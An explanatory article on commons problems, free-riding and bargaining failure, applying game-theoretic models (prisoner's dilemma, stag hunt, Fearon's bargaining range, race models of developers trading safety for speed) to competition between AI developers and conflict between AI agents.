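# AI development races and competition for shared resources as commons problems

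## What are a commons problem, a free-rider problem and a bargaining failure?

A commons problem arises when each user gains by taking more of something shared, but all end up worse off than if they had held back. Overfishing is the standard example. Each boat earns more from a bigger catch, but together the boats deplete the fish. Economists, ecologists and political scientists have studied such problems for decades, mostly in fisheries, pastures, forests and groundwater. Researchers who worry about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) now apply the same reasoning to companies racing to build more capable systems, and to AI systems that draw on a shared pool of resources. A rival explanation comes from the study of war, and concerns two sides that fight over something even though both would be better off dividing it peacefully.

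### Four kinds of goods

Goods fall into four kinds, depending on whether anyone can keep other people from using them and whether one person's use leaves less for others.

| | Use leaves less for others | Use leaves others' share intact |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to keep people out** | Private good: a loaf of bread | Club good: a theatre performance |
| **Hard to keep people out** | Common-pool resource: fish in the sea | Public good: street lighting |

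The fish, theatre and street lamp examples come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem*. The top row causes few difficulties because a baker or a theatre manager can turn away people who do not pay. Most of the trouble is in the bottom row, where people take too much of a common-pool resource and pay for too little of a public good. They pay too little for street lamps, for example, because a lamp lights the way just as well for a neighbour who paid nothing.

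The boundaries between these kinds of goods are not sharp. People can share a theatre without competing for seats until it fills up, and a coast guard can close a fishery if a government pays for the ships. The kind of good also doesn't determine who owns it. A lake is a common-pool resource whether it belongs to a state, a company, a village or nobody.

### Free-riding

Suppose ten people share a resource, and each can take one more unit of it. A unit is worth 10 to the taker, but taking it wears the resource down, so all ten users, including the taker, lose 2 each. The taker ends up 8 better off, while the other nine lose 18 between them. Economists call that 18 an externality, meaning a harm or benefit that an action brings to people other than the one who acts. Because the taker doesn't bear it, each user is 8 better off taking a unit, however many others do the same. So all ten take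 one. Each gains 10 but loses 2 for each of the ten units taken, which leaves everyone 10 worse off than if they had all held back.

Even a user who foresees this outcome does better by taking, because refraining while the other nine take leaves that user at minus 18 instead of minus 10. General taking is therefore a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only their own. Restraint helps those who practise it only if enough users join in. If six refrain and four take, each of the six ends at minus 8, slightly better than under general taking, and each of the four ends at plus 2. The four are free-riding, which means enjoying a shared benefit or imposing a shared cost without bearing their part of the burden. Any of the six could still gain 8 by taking too.

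The trap arises because the unit's value, 10, lies between what the taker loses (2) and what the whole group loses (20). If the group had only four users, the total loss would be 8, and taking the unit would do more good than harm. If one owner held the whole resource, that owner would bear the full loss of 20 and would leave the unit alone.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a free-rider problem is likely to arise when what each member gets depends mainly on how much the others contribute, each member loses more by contributing than they gain from it, and one member's choice has little effect on what the others do. Contributing can mean restraint, as with the ten users, or payment. Economists' experiments on payment often use a public goods game. Say ten players start with 10 each, and the experimenter triples whatever they put into a pot and divides it equally among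 all ten. A player who puts in 10 gets 3 of it back. Everyone ends with 30 if all pay in and with 10 if nobody does, but each player is 7 better off keeping the money, whatever the others do.

In the eighteenth century, David Hume identified another reason that group size matters. Two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they own together, because each knows that the project will fail if he doesn't do his part. Among a thousand owners, each looks for an excuse to leave the work to the rest. Real people are less calculating than the players in these examples. Many contribute because they care what others think of them, and many refuse, even when contributing would benefit them, because they hate being taken advantage of.

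### Hardin's pasture

The ecologist Garrett Hardin gave the best-known version of the argument in *Tragedy of Freedom in a Commons*, a passage from his 1968 article in *Science*. He took the scenario from an 1833 pamphlet by William Forster Lloyd. Herdsmen graze cattle on a pasture open to all. A herdsman who adds one animal keeps all the proceeds, a gain of nearly +1, but bears only a fraction of the −1 in damage from overgrazing, because all the herdsmen share it. He therefore keeps adding animals, and so does everyone else. Hardin concluded that "freedom in a commons brings ruin to all." He thought people were wearing out the oceans and the American national parks for the same reason. He considered selling the parks, or keeping them public and rationing entry by auction, merit, lottery or queue. He found every option objectionable but insisted that people choose one.

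The pasture differs from the case of the ten users because a few cows do a large pasture no harm. The damage begins only when the herds approach what the land can carry. The best amount of grazing is therefore well above zero, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) points out that rules forcing every herdsman off the grass would restrict grazing too much.

A more serious weakness is Hardin's assumption that a shared pasture has no rules. He later partly conceded this, and his restatement on the economics site Econlib says that an "unmanaged" commons ends in ruin. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom found many commons that their users had sustained. She shared the 2009 Nobel Prize in economics for this work, and the prize's public summary, *Economic governance*, describes common property as "often surprisingly well managed".

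### Three games that look alike

Game theorists usually simplify such situations to games between two players, who each choose to cooperate or defect. Three of these games come up often and are easy to confuse. The payoffs below come from Baumann's *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022). The first number in each cell is the payoff to the player who picks the row.

| Prisoner's dilemma | Other cooperates | Other defects |
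|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Defect** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

The prisoner's dilemma is named after a story about two suspects in separate cells. A prosecutor offers each suspect freedom if he testifies and his partner stays silent. Testifying brings a lighter sentence whatever the partner does, so both testify, and both do worse than if they had stayed silent. In the table, defecting earns 4 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector, so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium. A promise to cooperate doesn't change this if it can't be enforced, because each player gains by breaking it whether or not the other keeps theirs. A binding contract that fined defectors more than 1 would make cooperation the better choice whatever the other player did.

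| Stag hunt | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a stag hunt, two hunters can bring down a stag together, or each can hunt hare alone. Neither gains by switching to hare while the other hunts stag, so mutual cooperation is a Nash equilibrium. Mutual defection is also one, because a hunter who goes after the stag alone catches nothing. Each hunter's best choice therefore depends on how much they trust the other. With these payoffs, stag is the better bet for a hunter who thinks the other is more likely than not to hunt stag too. Talk alone may not create that trust, because even a hunter who has decided on hare does better if the other hunts stag (a payoff of 3 rather than 1), and so would say "stag" either way.

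| Chicken | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Defect** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

In Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, and cooperating means swerving. Each wants the other to swerve, but a driver who is sure the other will go straight does better to swerve, for a payoff of 1, than to crash, for a payoff of 0. So there are two equilibria, each with one winner, and which one occurs depends on threats. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window wins, unless the other driver has just done the same.

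Baumann sorts the games by two motives: greed, the wish to exploit a cooperator, and fear of being exploited while cooperating. The stag hunt involves only fear, Chicken only greed, and the prisoner's dilemma both. He calls all three social dilemmas. Under a stricter definition, a social dilemma is a game in which each player does better by not cooperating, yet all do better if all cooperate. Only the prisoner's dilemma meets that definition, and the ten users are playing a version of it with more players. The three games also need different remedies. Hunters in the stag hunt need only reassurance that the others will cooperate, so fines are wasted effort. Reassurance is dangerous in Chicken, because a driver who feels sure that the other will swerve does better by going straight.

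### Bargaining failure

Parties often have to choose among many possible agreements, some better for one party and some for the other. The tables leave out this choice, since everyone in them already knows what cooperating would be. A bargaining failure occurs when the parties end up in a damaging conflict even though some agreement would have left all of them better off.

The political scientist James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) gives a simple case in which two equally strong sides dispute a prize of 100. If they fight, the winner takes the whole prize, and each side loses 20 from the fighting whether or not it wins. Each side therefore expects half of 100, less 20, which is 30. Together they expect 60, because the fight destroys the other 40. Both sides would do better to agree on any split that gives each more than 30, and a side offered exactly 30 is indifferent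 between accepting and fighting.

Fearon calls this set of splits the bargaining range. Suppose the prize is worth 1, side A wins with probability *p*, and fighting costs the two sides *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub>. A will accept any share above *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub>, and B will let A have any share below *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>. The width of the range is therefore *c*<sub>A</sub> + *c*<sub>B</sub>, the total cost of the war. Unequal strength shifts the range but doesn't eliminate it. If A wins four times out of five, the range for A's share runs from 60 to 100 percent of the prize, and B should accept a small share rather than fight.

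This makes war puzzling. Fearon argues that several familiar accounts of war don't explain why the two sides passed over a split that both would have preferred. These accounts point to the lack of a world government to stop states from fighting, the fact that a state may expect to profit from a war, and free-riding within alliances.

Bargaining may fail because the prize cannot be divided. Fearon accepts this logic but doubts that it applies often, since the parties can usually add money, bring in another issue or draw lots. For example, the quarrel that led to the Franco-Prussian War was over which prince should take the Spanish throne. The candidates could in principle have alternated, but custom and domestic politics ruled this out. That leaves two standard reasons why the parties fail to agree on a split.

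Private information is one of them. If each side feels certain of victory, each expects 100 less 20 and will not settle for under 80, so no division of 100 satisfies both. Milder overconfidence also rules out a deal, because once both put their own chances above 70 per cent, each wants more than half. Fearon argues that fully rational parties with the same evidence would agree on the odds, so if they disagree, one knows something the other does not, perhaps about its own weapons or will to fight. Telling the other side may not resolve the disagreement, because a weak side gains by pretending to be strong. The other party may therefore discount even a strong side's honest claim.

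The other reason is a commitment problem, in which a deal that everyone would prefer fails because someone will later have reason to break it and cannot be held to it. Both sides may know the odds exactly and like the 50–50 split. But if one side expects the other to take its 50 and later demand more, and no court or police force would prevent this, the split is worth less than 50 to the first side. Powell (2006) traces several forms of this problem to large, rapid shifts in power.

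### Which pattern fits AI?

The ten users would keep taking even if they knew everything about one another, because ignorance was never the cause. But the two disputants would have no reason to fight if they had full information and a way to bind themselves. A user who takes also pushes most of the damage onto others, whereas each side in a war suffers heavily from its own decision to fight. An enforceable agreement would save the ten users as well, but to write one they would have to bargain over how much each gives up.

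Both patterns already appear in the literature on AI. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists social dilemmas among the ways in which AI systems with different goals could come into conflict, and treats private information and difficulty making credible commitments as separate risk factors. A danger may well have some of each, but it matters which dominates because the remedies differ. A cap or a charge on taking would help the ten users, while the two disputants need ways to verify each other's claims and to guarantee a deal. When AI developers, or the systems they build, put everyone at risk, are they more like ten users wearing out a shared resource, or like two sides missing a bargain that both would have preferred?

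## Why do some researchers expect AI conflict to come from failed bargaining?

Jesse Clifton's 2021 overview lists five reasons why capable AI systems might end up in conflict, and free-riding is not one of them. Clifton wrote it for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works to prevent suffering on a vast scale.

1. Each side has private information about its own strength or resolve.
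2. The sides face a commitment problem, for example because one expects to grow stronger later.
3. One side mistakes a harmless act for a breach and punishes it. A false warning of a nuclear launch could start a war in this way.
4. The sides have committed themselves to incompatible demands, like two drivers in Chicken who have both thrown out the steering wheel.
5. A side has no wish to find a deal, or wants to harm the other for its own sake.

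The first two are the reasons Fearon (1995) gave for war between states. Any of the first four could make bargaining fail between AI systems that faithfully serve their owners, just as they make it fail between human negotiators. Solving alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend, would therefore not remove these four.

Clifton doubts that intelligence is enough for AI systems to foresee the waste of conflict and find a deal. An agent has to predict its rival from limited data, and the rival has reason to conceal the facts that matter, so two very intelligent agents may disagree badly about whether a threat is a bluff. Leaving the problem to later, smarter systems doesn't avoid it, because the earlier systems would have to bargain over what their successors should be like.

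### More than one way to cooperate

The fourth reason leads Clifton to criticize how researchers study cooperation. Many train learning agents in sequential social dilemmas, which play out over many steps in a simulated world. Clifton objects that the dilemmas studied so far each have a single compelling cooperative outcome, as the prisoner's dilemma does, whereas real disputes tend to have several, which the parties rank differently. For example, two countries may both want a climate treaty while each sincerely believes that its own formula for sharing the emissions cuts is the fair one. Baumann, who had helped develop other ideas at the same center, makes the same criticism and adds that such a dispute can arise even when both sides know all the payoffs.

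The standard example is the game Battle of the Sexes, also called Bach or Stravinsky, in which two people want to go to a concert together but disagree about which one. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) used a lopsided version of it.

| Bach or Stravinsky | Other picks Bach | Other picks Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **Bach** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
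| **Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Going to either concert together is a Nash equilibrium. Bach gives the players 4 and 1, which is the larger total, while Stravinsky gives them 2 each, which is better for whoever does worst. If they toss a coin they can both see, they average 3 and 1.5, which gives the highest product of the two payoffs, another common measure of a good bargain. All three standards treat the players alike, so fair-minded people could defend any of them. The standards would no longer conflict if Bach gave 3 and 2 and Stravinsky gave 2 and 3, because the coin toss would then satisfy all three.

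Nobody can free-ride in this game, because a player who doesn't choose the same concert as the other gets nothing. If two agents fail, it is because they could not agree on which concert to attend.

### Agents that trained apart

Two companies might train negotiating systems separately, so that the systems first interact after release. To imitate this, Stastny and colleagues scored agents in self-play, where an agent is paired with the partner it trained with, and in cross-play, where it is paired with an agent from a different training run.

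The experiments used two learning algorithms that usually produce cooperation. In LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness), each agent accounts for how its own updates will change what its opponent learns next. The other algorithm is related to tit-for-tat. The designer picks a standard of fairness, and the agent learns how both players would act under it and starts punishing its partner when the partner acts differently.

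In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, LOLA agents from separate training runs cooperated every time they were paired. In the lopsided concert game, agents did well with their training partners, but different runs settled on different concerts. When an agent used to Bach met one used to Stravinsky, they could keep choosing different concerts and each get a payoff of 0.

Another game combines both problems. A red and a blue player move around a grid collecting coins. Joint coins require both players to step on them at once and reward one player more than the other. Solo coins can be collected by one player alone. The players earn the highest total by always going for the joint coins, but a player who cares about equality would sometimes let the less favoured player take a solo coin. Scores run from 0, a complete breakdown, to 1, the best result by at least one of the fairness standards used.

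With the tit-for-tat algorithm, separately trained agents averaged 0.82 when both aimed for the highest total and 0.95 when both also penalised inequality. When each player used a different standard, the score was either 0.92 or 0.12, depending on which player used which. Conflict probably starts when the less favoured player takes a solo coin as fair compensation and the other treats it as theft. The agents did class some of each other's fair-minded moves as cheating and punished them.

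Giving some agents a set of acceptable standards instead of one helped a good deal. Before punishing its partner, such an agent checks whether the partner is following another standard in the set, and if so it picks again from the set. In the pairing that had scored 0.12, giving a set to the total-maximising agent raised the score to 0.91, and giving one to the equality-minded agent raised it to 0.69.

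But flexible agents are easy to exploit. One that accepts either standard will end up following whichever its stubborn partner insists on. The concert game shows why better design can't remove this problem completely. Suppose each player holds out for its favourite concert, using a strategy that belongs to an equilibrium. Then neither can get more than it would by giving way, which is 2 for the first player and 1 for the second. If holding out gave a player more, giving way would not be its best reply, and the other player's strategy would not belong to an equilibrium. So some partners can exploit any agent that always avoids this limit, whatever standard its partner follows.

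Clifton suggests that developers could agree beforehand on the standards their agents will use when they bargain. Another proposal limits the damage when bargaining fails. An agent takes on a surrogate goal, such as caring that nobody presses a certain harmless button. Anyone who wants to coerce the agent then threatens to press the button instead of threatening something the agent really values. If neither side backs down, the only result is that the button gets pressed. This works only if the agents can see enough of each other's workings to know that the surrogate goal is real.

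The experiments used small games and agents that knew each other's payoffs, so they are weak evidence of how often real systems would clash. Separate training also didn't always produce disagreement. When Stastny and colleagues used LOLA in the new coin game, nearly all runs settled on something close to equality, and the few they labelled differently caused little extra trouble. Developers that use similar data and methods might also end up with systems that share an idea of fairness.

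### Language models at the bargaining table

Large language models might avoid these failures because they have learned from much of the same human writing and can talk to each other. Results since 2025 are partly encouraging but inconclusive. In *FAIRGAME* (2025), agents built on language models tended to coordinate in repeated rounds of Battle of the Sexes, but coordination dropped sharply when the researchers gave them selfish personalities. The study reports results separately for each model, so they are closer to self-play than to cross-play.

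*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) compared how humans, language models and statistical agents traded in the same bargaining game. The statistical agents pushed hard for gains and often rejected offers. Humans made concessions out of fairness, and the language models bargained cautiously and accepted most offers. An agent that accepts most offers will seldom deadlock, but a tougher opponent can exploit it, just as in the coin game. A company whose agent kept getting poor terms would have reason to make it more stubborn.

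*Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) argues, more hopefully, that reasoning agents can reach a Nash equilibrium in repeated games without special training. But its prediction that they will reach one particular cooperative equilibrium depends on something first making it easier to choose among the equilibria.

Hammond and colleagues came closer to testing models that had been trained separately. They fine-tuned one copy of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, to pull over to the right for emergency vehicles, as is the convention in America, and another to pull over to the left, as in India. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without the special training. Both drivers had the goal of letting the ambulance through, so the failures came from incompatible conventions rather than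 conflicting interests. The researchers expect such failures to become rarer as AI systems get better at communicating and at predicting one another. They are less hopeful about bargaining, because more capable agents still have an incentive to hide what they know.

### Bargaining first, then enforcement

Scholars of international relations had a similar argument in the 1980s and 1990s. Many treated cooperation between states as a repeated prisoner's dilemma, while others thought Battle of the Sexes was the more common problem. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argued that states face both problems in turn. There are nearly always many ways to write a treaty, so states must first bargain over which version to adopt, as in Battle of the Sexes. Once they have chosen one, each is tempted to break it, as in a prisoner's dilemma.

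In his model, two states must choose between two deals, one better for each of them. Both hold out, which hurts them both, until one gives in. They then play a repeated prisoner's dilemma under the chosen deal, in which a cheater gains until the other side notices. How the states bargain depends on what they expect to happen in this second stage. If they think no deal would hold, they have no reason to bargain seriously. If going without an agreement hurts both equally, a lopsided deal is harder to enforce than an even one, because the state with the smaller share has less to lose by cheating.

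In Fearon's model, patience can delay agreement. Patience is usually thought to help states cooperate, because a state that cares about the future has more to fear from retaliation if it cheats. Fearon accepts this but points out that patience also makes the better deal more valuable and waiting for it less painful. Suppose the better deal is worth 1 a year more than the worse one, holding out costs each side 5 a year compared with giving in, and both discount the future by 10 percent a year. In the slowest equilibrium, they take a year on average to agree. If they discount by only 5 percent, they take two years. This result depends partly on there being just two possible deals. When the parties can split the difference in many ways, bargaining theory makes no clear prediction about delay.

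The Cold War arms race shows both stages. In the 1950s the Soviet Union refused to allow inspections on its territory, and arms control talks were not serious. In the early 1960s satellites began to make it possible to check on missiles from above. The main difficulty in the talks that led to a 1972 treaty was then agreeing on which missiles to count and how many each side could have. Fear of cheating only partly explains the earlier failure. In Fearon's reading, the Americans were also holding out for better terms, though to an outsider the race looked like a prisoner's dilemma. John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, wrote in 1955 that the Soviet economy could not keep up the race indefinitely, and that the United States should not give up this bargaining advantage without getting much in return.

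He also gives a reason to be careful with evidence from negotiations. Case studies of treaty talks often find that governments worried more about who would back down than about who would cheat. But governments bargain seriously only when they think a deal could hold, so these studies miss disputes in which fear of cheating kept talks from starting. As a result, they overstate bargaining's share of the problem.

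### How much of the critique survives?

Hammond and colleagues, who include Clifton, also allow for both explanations. They divide failures among AI agents into miscoordination between agents with the same goal, conflict between agents with different goals, and collusion, which is cooperation that nobody else wants, as when pricing programs keep prices high at customers' expense. They use "conflict" for any case in which agents with partly opposed goals miss a chance to make someone better off without making anyone worse off. That includes wars and lawsuits, but also the exhaustion of a shared natural resource. Social dilemmas are the first of their three examples, followed by military uses and coercion. They discuss bargaining later, under unequal information, one of their seven risk factors.

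They acknowledge that other people use the word more narrowly, which explains part of the disagreement. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) had counted social dilemmas among the failures of cooperation that could prove catastrophic. The list of five reasons covers only why parties that could make a deal would fight instead. A company that skimps on safety need not be fighting anyone, and most of the people it endangers take no part in any negotiation. Even the third reason, punishing a breach that never happened, usually depends on breaches being tempting, since otherwise there would be little reason to watch for them.

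The two kinds of game are also harder to separate than the critique implies. As Fearon notes, almost any game with mixed motives can become a bargaining problem if the players repeat it indefinitely, because many different arrangements then become self-enforcing. The repeated prisoner's dilemma seems to have one cooperative outcome mainly because the players are identical and equal treatment stands out. Fishing crews with boats of different sizes, for example, would have to bargain over quotas.

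That strengthens the complaint about sequential social dilemmas. A training method may produce cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma and still fail between systems from different developers, and the concert game shows that this can happen even when there is no temptation to free-ride. Developers could have the same problem. Companies that all wanted to slow down would still have to decide whether the leader should stop first or everyone should accept the same limit, which would preserve the leader's advantage. Each could defend its preferred answer as fair, and if Fearon is right, the longer they expected the agreement to last, the longer they might argue over its terms.

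## Why would rival developers each spend too little on safety?

Formal models of the race between AI developers mostly leave out bargaining. Each developer decides alone how careful to be, with no binding agreements, and researchers use the models to work out how careful developers will be when each is responding as well as it can to the others' choices. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a model that several later papers extend or dispute.

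### A race between two teams

Each team has a capability, *c*, which measures how good it is at building AI, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score in the race is *c* − *s*. The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, where *s* is the winning team's safety level.

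A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here *e* stands for enmity, which ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams have capabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, enmity is 0.8, and each team knows all of this. If both take every precaution, the stronger team wins and gets 1, while the weaker gets 0.2. But the weaker team could win by cutting its safety to just under 0.8, which would give it nearly an 80 percent chance of getting 1 instead of a certain 0.2. The stronger team can then retake the lead by cutting its own safety a little, the weaker team cuts again, and so on.

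The cuts stop when the stronger team's safety reaches 0.25. To overtake it, the weaker team would have to cut its own safety below 0.05, and winning would then be worth less than 0.05. Losing is worth 0.05, because it brings a 25 percent chance of a payoff of 0.2. So the weaker team stops cutting, and the race ends with a 75 percent chance of disaster. The stronger team wins, as it would have if neither team had cut safety, but its expected payoff has fallen from 1 to 0.25, and the weaker team's from 0.2 to 0.05.

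More generally, if the stronger team leads by Δ and has a safety level of *s*, the weaker team can win with a safety level just under *s* − Δ. This beats losing only if *s* − Δ > (1 − *e*)*s*, or equivalently *s* > Δ/*e*. The winner's safety therefore settles at Δ/*e*, or at 1 if Δ/*e* is greater than 1. In the example, doubling the gap to 0.4 or halving the enmity would raise the winner's safety to 0.5. Two exactly equal teams end up with no safety, however mild their enmity.

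Free-riding accounts for only part of this result. When the winner cuts safety, it also imposes an externality on the loser by reducing the loser's chance of getting 1 − *e*. At an enmity of 1, the loser gets nothing whether or not the cuts cause a disaster, so of the two teams, only the winner bears the added risk. The payoffs don't include harm to anyone outside the race.

A team's gain from cutting corners also depends on how much capabilities vary between teams. Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. If μ is large, the most capable team usually wins, and skimping on safety adds little to a team's chances. If μ is close to 0, teams differ so little that they take no precautions.

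### Does it help to know how close a rival is?

In the example both teams knew each other's capability. Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when each team knows only its own, and when it doesn't know even that. The last case may sound odd, but a team can know its budget and staff without knowing how hard AI is to build. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

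| What each team knows | Skill matters a lot, high enmity (μ = 3, *e* = 1) | Skill matters little, moderate enmity (μ = 0.5, *e* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 50% |
| Only its own | 15% | 78% |
| Both teams' | 30% | 67% |

In this model, the race is always safest when neither team knows either team's capability. Which of the other two cases is more dangerous depends on how much skill matters. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak, so the winner has taken risks only when both teams are weak. When both capabilities are public, the winner takes risks whenever the teams are close in capability, even if both are strong. As skill matters more, two weak teams become rare much faster than two closely matched ones, so public information becomes the more dangerous case.

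In the model, the higher score always wins, so luck plays no part. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) changed this assumption in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, and doing so also changed the finding about information. They gave each side a probability of winning that rises with its lead, at a rate they call decisiveness. If decisiveness is 1, a lead of 0.2 gives a 55 percent chance of winning. At 5 it gives 73 percent, and at 20 it gives 98 percent. As decisiveness grows without limit, the results approach those of the earlier model.

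With an enmity of 0.9 and capabilities of up to 1.44, public knowledge was more dangerous than private knowledge when decisiveness was above about 6, and safer when it was below. Close rivals who know each other's capabilities neglect safety because a slight advantage wins the race, and both quickly become more careful when luck makes that advantage matter less. Rivals who don't know each other's capabilities respond less to luck, because the danger in their case comes from teams that believe they are weak, and a little luck barely changes those teams' calculations.

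The American and Soviet missile race of the 1950s illustrates the risk of secrecy. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States rushed to build its own missiles. By 1961, when it learned the truth, it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that a credible Soviet disclosure might have prevented the race. They cite Sputnik, the first satellite, as the opposite case, because its public launch in 1957 showed the Americans that they had a close rival and made them hurry. These examples fit the theory but are weak tests of it. The missile race, in particular, was mostly about how many weapons to build rather than how carefully to build one, which is the model's subject.

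If they are right, disclosure would calm AI developers while nobody knows which methods will work, but could intensify the race near the end, when a lead of a few months might decide it. They expect a lead to become more decisive as a technology matures. For example, physicists in several countries were still publishing major results on nuclear fission around 1940, but the work became secret and hurried once a bomb looked achievable.

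A clear lead doesn't make a race safer in every model either. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which also concerns races between states, a lagging state that is only moderately hostile or not very capable won't use a risky technology until it has caught up. But Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a 2021 finding by Stafford and colleagues that a wider gap raises the risk when hostility is high. A very hostile state that is far behind may see early, unsafe use as its only chance.

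Emery-Xu and colleagues also dropped the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster, since a developer that eventually loses may run dangerous tests along the way. Overall safety is then an average of what both sides do, which makes it a public good on which each can free-ride. If neither developer knows its own or its rival's capabilities, enmity is 0.9, and both sides' precautions count equally, each chooses only 55 percent of the safety it would choose if the winner's precautions alone mattered, unless both were already completely safe.

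### Dividing a budget between speed and safety

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides a limited pool of resources between speed and safety. Putting more into speed raises its chance of building AGI first, while safety work lowers the chance that its AGI brings doom but delays its arrival.

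If an industry has a fixed amount of money, talent and computing power, ten firms sharing it will spend more of it on speed and less on safety than two firms would. A firm with no rivals can slow down and still build AGI later, but one with nine rivals is likely to be beaten to it. So with more firms, AGI arrives sooner, and the chance of doom once it arrives is higher.

The number of firms also affects what AGI is worth to a firm that builds it. Below a critical number, a firm expects to gain from reaching AGI even after accounting for the risk of catastrophe. Above it, safety is so poor that a firm expects to lose by reaching AGI, but the firms race anyway. Dziuda explains in UChicago Harris (2026), an article from the policy school where two of the three economists work, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

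This cutoff also determines whether better-funded firms are safer. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but they make it safer when there are few firms and more dangerous when there are many. This is probably because a firm with few rivals expects to profit from AGI and so has something to protect, and extra money lets it buy more safety without falling behind. In a crowded race, a firm is mainly trying to keep others from getting there first, so it spends extra money on that. A tax on resources or a limit on computing power could therefore make AGI less safe in an industry with few firms.

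The three economists find that promises to slow down can help if rivals believe them. When one firm commits to more safety and less speed, the others' best reply is to slow down too, unlike in a prisoner's dilemma, and all of them can end up better off. A government project that put safety first could similarly slow the race. By the same logic, companies have a selfish reason to ask for regulation, since a rule that binds everyone lets each of them be more careful without falling behind.

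### When the catastrophe drops out of the decision

The idea that a firm may as well race is the whole basis of Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. In his model, two players can each deploy AGI, and the first to do so pays a cost of *I*. With probability π the AGI is safe and produces a prize worth *V*. Otherwise it ruins both players, who each lose *D*. If the winner takes the whole prize, the payoffs are:

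- Leader: π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*
- Follower: −(1 − π)*D*

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves π*V* − *I*, because the ruin term is the same in both and cancels. A player that is certain its rival will deploy if it doesn't should therefore go first whenever π*V* is greater than *I*, no matter how terrible the ruin would be.

Suppose the prize is 100, leading costs 10, the chance of safety is 50 percent, and each player loses 200 if ruin occurs. The leader can expect 50 − 100 − 10 = −60 and the follower −100, so leading is better by 40. If each player lost 2,000 instead, the leader could expect −960 and the follower −1,000, and leading would still be better by 40.

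With these numbers, a player prefers leading to following once the prize exceeds 20, but leading has a positive expected value only above 220. Tan calls the range in between, where players deploy at an expected loss, the "suicide region". A planner who cared about both players would wait until the prize reached 420, because the planner would count the ruin once for each player. Making the ruin worse raises the 220 and 420 thresholds but not the threshold of 20, so the suicide region grows.

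This is a more extreme case of free-riding than Hardin's commons. Hardin's herdsman bears a fraction of the damage from each cow he adds, and he can avoid that fraction by not adding the cow. Tan's player avoids no damage by holding back, because the rival will cause the same damage anyway.

That last step is an assumption, however, and most of the result depends on it. Suppose the two players must each choose without seeing the other's move, and that a world in which neither deploys is worth 0 to both. If both deploy, chance decides who is first. With the original numbers, the game is:

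| Prize of 100 | Other waits | Other deploys |
|---|---|---|
| **Wait** | 0, 0 | −100, −60 |
| **Deploy** | −60, −100 | −80, −80 |

The game is a stag hunt, in which each player does best to deploy if its rival deploys and to wait if its rival waits. A player should wait if it thinks the chance of its rival deploying is below 75 percent. If the loss from ruin is 2,000, this threshold rises to 98 percent, so a worse catastrophe does give players who aren't sure their rival will deploy more reason to wait. The game becomes a prisoner's dilemma when the prize is between 220 and 420. At 300, for example, a player that deploys alone expects to gain 40, but if both deploy, each loses 30 on average.

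Tan discusses a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon that reaches a similar conclusion, in which safe development becomes a stable equilibrium once the harm from misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of being first. Tan replies that their model describes the decision to enter a race, whereas his describes a race already under way, in which each side assumes the other will accelerate. Some developers may think this way, but the suicide region then depends on what rivals believe about each other, and evidence could change those beliefs. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also finds that adding a growing existential risk to a model of the race can create conditions for cooperation.

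The ruin term no longer cancels if a player believes it is the safer developer. Suppose it gives its own AGI a 60 percent chance of being safe and its rival's only 50 percent. Going first then lowers its chance of losing 200 from 50 to 40 percent, which adds 20 to the expected payoff. Tan calls this gain the saviour premium. It grows with the size of the catastrophe, so the developers who fear AI most have the strongest reason to hurry, as long as each thinks the others are more careless. Two rivals can each believe they are the safer one, though at least one must be wrong. A developer that trusted its rival's precautions more than its own would have a reason to hold back.

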